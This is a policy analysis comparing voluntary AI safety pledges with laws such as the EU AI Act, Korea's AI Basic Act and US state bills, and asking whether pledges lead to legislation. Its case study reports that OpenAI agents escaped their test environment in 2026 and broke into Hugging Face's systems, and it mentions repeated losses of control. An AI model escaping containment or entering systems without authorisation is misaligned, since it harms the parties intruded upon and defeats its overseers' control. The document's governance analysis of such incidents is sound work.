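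South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the country co-hosted the Seoul summit. The law took effect on 22 January 2026. It promotes the industry and requires companies to disclose their use of generative AI to users and to take extra care with "high-impact" uses such as medical devices and loan decisions.

Developers of the largest models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life. They must also run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. A government decree sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training, ten times the EU's figure, and adds further conditions. This probably excludes most Korean developers.

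The Korean law applies to foreign companies whose activities affect the country's market or users, and the larger ones must appoint a representative there. It exempts AI built and used only for defence or national security. The ministry can investigate and order a company to correct a breach, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing any. That is a negligible sum for a frontier developer, so compliance depends mostly on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the Korean government.

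### Pledge and law side by side

| Subject | Pledges | EU AI Act | South Korea's act | Council of Europe convention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is bound | Nobody in law; those who endorse are expected to comply | Every provider with a general-purpose model on the EU market | AI businesses that affect the Korean market or users | States that ratify, once it is in force |
| Precision | Usually low, with a few dated promises | Exact threshold, broad duties, detail in the code | Exact computing figure, broad duties | Broad principles |
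| Outside checks | Mostly by evaluators the company chooses | AI Office can demand documents and test models | Ministry can investigate | States report to one another |
| Penalties | Criticism, or removal from a list | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of the model | Up to 30 million won | No fines |
| Exit | At any time, often without an announcement | Provider leaves the EU market | Company stops serving the Korean market | State gives notice and leaves after about three months |
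| Amendment | A new text within months | New legislation, though the Commission can adjust the threshold | New legislation or a new decree | Agreement among the parties |
| Reach | Wherever the company operates | Foreign providers that offer models in the EU | Foreign companies with an effect in Korea | The territory of each party |

A law also covers companies that would not volunteer, whereas pledges tend to attract companies that already have safety teams. DeepSeek made neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments, but if it offers a model in the EU, it needs a copyright policy and technical documentation like any other provider.

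The Act is more precise than the pledges about which models it covers. The White House left each company to judge whether its models were covered, whereas the Act sets a threshold for the number of operations used in training, which a developer can count with much less room for argument. However, computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because a better training method can produce a more capable model with fewer operations. The Commission can partly correct for this by designating models below the threshold, provided that it notices them.

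A company can leave a pledge with very little consequence, but to escape the Act it would have to leave the European market, which few frontier developers would do. A signatory can drop the Code of Practice more easily, but it would then have to prove its compliance another way.

#### Speed and geography

Pledges are much quicker to put in place than binding laws. The G7 took five months to produce the Hiroshima code. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine a model provider until August 2026, more than five years later. The original proposal dealt with uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had no rules for general-purpose models.

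Uuk disputes the usual story that ChatGPT caught the EU unprepared. He works for the Future of Life Institute, which had warned about the gap in August 2021, so he is partly defending a change his own organisation wanted. But the timeline supports his main point. Member states began discussing separate treatment for these models in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and negotiators added tiered duties before they agreed on the law in December 2023. Leaving the detail to a code also lets experts revise the tests without reopening the Act.

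Legislators can move faster when they want to. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, in November 2025, and it was in force by 27 July 2026, which is quick for EU legislation. Governments mostly used it to give companies more time. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, it postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the duties for general-purpose models.

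Pledges can also apply in more places than a law. If a developer keeps a new model out of Europe, the Act gives the AI Office no authority over it. The developer's promise in Seoul to stop if the risks are intolerable still applies, because it covers every country. A country with no AI law may therefore benefit more from a pledge that companies keep than from a European statute. It can also benefit indirectly from the statute, since a developer that fixes a dangerous fault for the AI Office will probably fix it for all its users.

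### Where the law is weak too

A legal duty has little effect unless someone checks compliance. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in Uuk's newsletter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. If a provider reported that a training run stayed just below 10^25 operations, the AI Office would need access to computing records, and staff able to read them, to verify the claim. The three organisations ask the EU to build that capacity and to follow requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

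Four months without a fine is too short to call enforcement a failure. The Commission has to gather evidence that would survive a court challenge, and losing a case over a rushed decision would weaken the law more than deciding slowly. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the Commission's actions in its first three to six months will probably shape enforcement for years. That gives it until about February 2027.

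Politics could delay it further. Soares reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. A government can usually ignore a broken pledge without explaining itself, but if a regulator avoids using a legal power because it fears trade retaliation, companies learn that the law is negotiable.

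The AI Office has some ways to learn about a breach without relying on the provider. It has opened a complaints tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on a provider's model, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A panel of 60 independent experts supports its work. National authorities, which enforce most of the Act's other rules, were behind schedule. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, though the deadline was August 2025. The delay matters less for frontier models, because the AI Office supervises those directly.

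### One incident under four instruments

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems without authorisation. The White House commitments of 2023, the Hiroshima code and the EU AI Act already existed. The Paris Call did not yet exist, but OpenAI signed it that November, so it is reasonable to ask what it would have added.

| Instrument | What OpenAI would have to do | By when | Whom it would tell |
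| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments | Work toward sharing information about the danger; report on its safety tests | No date for sharing; a report with each significant public release | Governments and other companies; the public |
| Hiroshima code | Test in secure environments, document the tests and work towards reporting incidents | No date, though the OECD questionnaire is due every 12 months | Other developers, governments, academics and civil society |
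| Paris Call | Have a way to interrupt the agents; strengthen early warning and incident reporting | No date | No named recipient |
| EU AI Act, if it applies | Report a serious incident and possible corrective measures | "Without undue delay"; five days under the Code of Practice | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Under the White House commitments, OpenAI could have fixed its test environment after learning of the break-in and waited two months to tell governments. It could still have claimed, with some justification, that it was working toward sharing information.

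The Hiroshima code addresses the cause of the incident more directly, because it advises developers to test in secure environments. An environment that agents can leave is not secure, so OpenAI would have fallen short of the code before anyone was required to report the incident. The code sets no penalty for this. It also advises developers to monitor for incidents after release, but that would not help much here, because the agents were still being tested.

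ABC Color reports that the Paris Call is the only one of the three pledges that specifically covers possible loss of control. It might have led OpenAI to build a better off-switch in advance. But an off-switch is useful only if somebody notices that the agents are misbehaving, and the signatories did not say who should be warned or how soon.

The EU AI Act specifies who receives incident reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to report "without undue delay" and notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to send one. OpenAI also signed the Code of Practice, under which a provider reports a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. The provider then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving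 the incident.

None of the four texts clearly requires a developer to warn an organisation whose systems the developer's agents have broken into. Hugging Face would have the strongest interest in a prompt warning, but it would have to rely on OpenAI's good sense or on other laws to get one.

#### Does the Act reach a model that nobody has released?

The Act's duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, and this may be the biggest gap in its coverage. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes Article 2(8), under which the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market or goes into service. This exemption appears to cover internal security tests. If so, a developer could lose control of its most capable model before its release and have no duty to report it.

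In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that companies cannot assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the EU AI Act. According to Andrš, OpenAI's technical report found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as placed on the market if it is used internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. If OpenAI's engineers relied on the research model to build ChatGPT, for example, the Commission could say that it was already on the market.

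The Act's preamble supports both sides. Recital 97 excludes models that a company uses before release only for research, development and prototyping. It also states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties of its own.

The Commission's guidelines offer another route, because they treat everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model, before and after release. If the research model came from the same run as a model that OpenAI already sold in Europe, the two might count as one. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Freshfields points out, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

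The case for coverage is strongest when the incident involves a released model, or an unreleased one that a company already uses in its daily work. It is weakest for a new model that has only run in laboratory tests, when the developer also knows least about how the model will behave. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch draw a similar distinction in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), concluding that the July incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Only the EU's courts can settle the question of coverage. Virkkunen has defended the Act by saying that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle, but the lawyers Constantin cites think the research exemption excludes testing.

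In practice, OpenAI did tell the AI Office. The Indian Express reports that, according to Commission officials, both OpenAI and Anthropic informed them before going public. Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models. Yicai reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from "a corporate blog post". Both statements could be true if the Commission received a confidential warning and did not pass it on to members of parliament.

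Timing also complicates enforcement. OpenAI's duties had been in force for almost a year by July 2026, but the Commission's power to fine began only on 2 August. The AI Office can still ask what happened and require better safeguards from now on. If the Commission tried to fine OpenAI for the incident itself, the company could object that the model was still being tested and that the Commission had no power to fine anyone at the time.

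## Do voluntary pledges lead to law or delay it?

Governments have often presented AI pledges as a step toward law. The White House described its 2023 commitments that way, and Canada issued a voluntary code that September to apply until Parliament could pass an AI bill. Critics of voluntary pledges think instead that governments lose interest in legislating once companies have signed one.

### The two arguments

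The case that pledges lead to law goes roughly as follows:

1. Legislators can't tell in advance which safety practices work. A pledge gets companies to try some of them while mistakes are still cheap to correct.
2. Once several companies follow a practice, others can't easily claim that it is impossible or ruinous. The companies that already pay for it also have a reason to want a law that makes their competitors pay too.
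3. Legislators are short of time and expertise, so they adopt wording and practices that already exist.
4. A pledge therefore makes a law on the same subject more likely, and probably better designed.

The case that pledges delay law starts from politics:

1. Governments regulate a new technology mostly when the public presses them to.
2. A pledge relieves some of that pressure, because ministers can show that they have done something.
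3. Companies help to write the pledge, so it reflects what they were already willing to do. A law that copies it will be equally undemanding.
4. Opponents of a bill can cite the pledge as proof that nobody needs one.
5. The law therefore comes later, asks for less, or never comes.

The same pledge can both lead to law and delay it. If legislators copy a pledge into a statute, it has led to law, but the companies that helped write the pledge have also shaped the statute. It is harder to tell whether the legislature would have acted sooner or more strictly if the companies had promised nothing.

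A failed pledge might also lead to law. Five days after the first White House commitments, Morar and Trivedi (2023) warned in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* that toothless self-regulation would anger Congress and might produce badly designed laws. They wanted deadlines, independent audits and a formal role for civil society, but thought even a much better pledge would be no substitute for legislation.

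### The United States: an order that lasted 15 months

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the first commitments. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model weights and what their red-teaming had found. Under the commitments, companies had only agreed to work toward sharing such information.

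No other pledge became a legal duty so quickly. The administration was already preparing the order when it obtained the commitments, so the commitments didn't cause it, but they probably made its requirements easier for companies to accept.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The commitments, which the White House had meant as a temporary measure, outlasted it. A statute would have been much harder to undo, but Congress never passed one. The commitments are not necessarily to blame. Congress has also failed for years to pass a comprehensive privacy law, which Morar and Trivedi wanted too, and company pledges on AI do not explain that failure.

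### What three states made compulsory

California's legislators were not satisfied with pledges. In August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit, they passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

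A year later he signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

The framework requirement closely resembles the Seoul promise. Anthropic endorsed the bill on the grounds that it would formalise what the company and other frontier developers already did, as one would expect if the first argument is right. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework risked bad publicity, and under the law it now risks a fine. However, the company still writes the framework, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the wording vague.

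New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires safety frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits. The states' rules on incident reporting go beyond anything companies had firmly promised.

The California bill that became law was the one closest to existing practice. This supports the claim that pledges make laws easier to pass, but also the claim that they make laws weaker, because SB 1047 would have required more.

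### Attempts to override the states

Congress can override state laws, a power called pre-emption. If it overrode the state laws on frontier models without replacing them with something comparable, little beyond the companies' own promises would constrain them.

Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) trace the main attempts:

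| Date | Attempt | Position at the end of November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, inside a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones | No court had ruled on the government's theory |
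| March 2026 | A White House plan for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress had not passed one |
| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws | The FTC had asked for comments |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on developers training models above 10^26 operations | One of its two sponsors was rewriting it |

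A president can't repeal a state law, as the privacy group EPIC has repeatedly argued. But a lawsuit can put pressure on a state before any judge rules. In May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's 2024 AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one. The department's task force has since become part of a larger one, which will also advise on legislation that avoids "burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

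The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the subject of the pledges. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the areas in which California, New York and Illinois have legislated. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on an earlier draft that would have blocked state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI. The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said of the provision that "three years is a lifetime in AI", at a debate described in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

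In November, Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, proposed a "floor" instead. If Congress gave developers ten days to report an incident, New York's 72-hour limit would remain in force because it is stricter, while the federal limit would replace California's 15 days. The comparison would be harder if one state set a short deadline for a few kinds of incident and another set a long deadline for many, because somebody would have to decide which law protects the public better.

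Companies have a fair case for a single standard. At the same debate, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA pointed out that states could define AI products differently and that small businesses would be least able to afford dealing with the differences. CCIA also claims that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on its own assumptions about how fast people adopt AI.

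PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association wants the federal government to oversee risks of national and international scope, and states to govern how people use AI in fields they already regulate. Under that division, a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, such as SB 53, would arguably be a federal matter. But if Congress took over the subject and then passed a weak law, the result would be worse for safety than the present patchwork of state laws.

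### Canada: a bridge to a bill that failed

Canada published its voluntary code on advanced generative AI on 27 September 2023. Companies that signed agreed to measures on safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight and similar subjects. The government said the code was meant to cover the period before binding rules took effect. Those rules were to come from the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a larger bill, C-27, already in Parliament.

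The bill lapsed in January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and Parliament's session ended. The code had no end date, so it remained in place without the law it was supposed to lead to. Evan Solomon, who became AI minister that May, wanted less emphasis on warnings and regulation. The Canadian government does not appear to have introduced a replacement for the AI part of the bill.

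The code probably did not cause Bill C-27 to fail, although the order of events seems to count against the first argument. The government introduced the bill in June 2022, well before the code, and it had trouble in the legislature from the start. It combined AI with privacy reform, and critics said it left most of the important duties to later regulations. Then a political crisis ended the session. The code may have mattered more afterwards, because a new government that preferred not to regulate already had the code to build on.

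### The United Kingdom: a promised bill with no date

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. The government had adopted as policy the first argument, that practices should be tried voluntarily and then put into law.

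The government has still not introduced the bill. Press reports in 2025 attributed the delay partly to ministers' wish to stay aligned with the Trump administration. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, wrote that the government was still struggling in October 2026 to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that month that Britain would "legislate wherever necessary". He announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before the House of Lords, to deal with loss of control and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the announcement. She added that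 the reporting duty might cover only the operators of essential services. If so, when an AI agent broke into a hospital's systems, the hospital would have to report it but the agent's developer would not.

According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the House of Commons committee on business and science asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session. It also asked for a regulator able to pause dangerous training and block a release. Developers had assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee wanted the regulator to be able to require independent checks of such claims.

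Britain's AI Security Institute still depends on voluntary cooperation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models, and that the British institute had only recently resumed testing. Companies had promised access, but their own government could stop them from providing it. A British statute might not have secured access to a model not yet on sale in Britain, though it could have made testing a condition of selling there.

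Voluntary access may itself make ministers cautious, since a strict bill could endanger the cooperation the institute relies on. Relief from public pressure is a less specific explanation for delay, and that pressure has grown. Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the world was at a "tipping point" and that the institute believed AI could outpace people's ability to control it, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. He has given a target date of November 2027 for his G20 compact, but none for the frontier AI bill at home.

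### Other ways a pledge can gain legal force

Voluntary pledges can gain legal force through courts and government contracts as well as legislatures. Prosecutors have started to use consumer-protection law against AI developers over their safety claims, and lawmakers have written voluntary technical standards into statutes. Enforcement through procurement terms and negligence cases is so far mostly a possibility.

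#### Consumer-protection law

A business that tells the public one thing and does another may have deceived its customers, even if no law required it to make the statement. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, partly on this ground. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but that it broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, missed signs that agents had already escaped.

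The state also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, a claim that doesn't depend on any promise. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had itself called the attack a "warning shot".

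The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. This may be because SB 53 defines a critical incident mostly by deaths, injuries or catastrophic risk, and nobody was hurt. The state has already obtained some information under the older laws. It says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though the company refused to give details of every incident.

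Four days earlier, four non-profit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask for a court order, not damages. All five companies had signed the White House accord six weeks before the suit, SpaceX through its subsidiary xAI. Private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, must show that they lost money or property. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices.

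No court appears to have ruled in any of these cases, or to have held a company liable for breaking the White House or Seoul commitments. A prosecutor could treat those commitments like any other public statement, but many would be hard to use because they are vague. A judge can decide whether a company published a report, but would struggle to decide whether it failed to "work toward" sharing information. Successful lawsuits might also lead developers to promise less, because a company that promises nothing is harder to accuse of deception.

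#### Procurement and technical standards

A government can make a supplier's safety promise legally binding by writing it into a purchase contract. The US government has used purchasing terms for other aims. An order Trump signed in July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. No government appears to have made the White House or Seoul commitments a condition of a contract, although a large customer could do so without a new statute.

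Technical standards have gone further into law. A Texas law in force since January 2026 lets a company accused of certain violations defend itself by showing that it substantially followed NIST's guidance on generative AI. The White House had cited NIST's risk framework in the 2023 commitments. The EU Code of Practice serves a similar purpose. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they take account of national and international standards.

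#### Reasonable care

In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and common industry practice is evidence of what was reasonable. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that commitments like the accord can shape expectations of reasonable care over time, even for companies that never signed. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's booking system and its developer had no outside auditor, the hospital's lawyer could show that six leading companies had agreed to hire one.

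A company that did hire an auditor would cite the same accord in its defence, but that might not be enough. In a 1932 American case, judges held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. No court appears to have decided a case on AI safety pledges this way. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies, which could bring such cases sooner.

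### Will the 2026 accord become law?

The signatories of the White House accord accepted that it might make sense to codify its four layers of controls later. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The only thing Trump asked Congress to write into law that day was the term "super intelligence".

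The accord is therefore serving as a reason not to legislate, much as the second argument predicts. But the administration had opposed new federal duties on developers long before September, so it probably would not have proposed any even without the accord.

The wording would need work before Congress could adopt it. A former US official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies notes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories "believe each company should implement" the controls, which is a statement of belief that no company could violate. The only thing the companies say they "will" do is hold regular meetings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the independent assessments and asks who audits the auditors. Her own firm sells such audits, but the question is a good one, and a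 statute could answer it by setting qualifications for auditors and rules on who pays them.

The elections of November 2026 improved the chances of a federal law. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan's revised bill would expand incident reporting and add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-sponsor has not agreed to the changes. The Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, and both chambers need two-thirds to override a veto, so Democrats can't pass the bill alone. Support from the six companies could help win Republican votes. Congress could ask each company which of the four layers it would accept as a legal duty.
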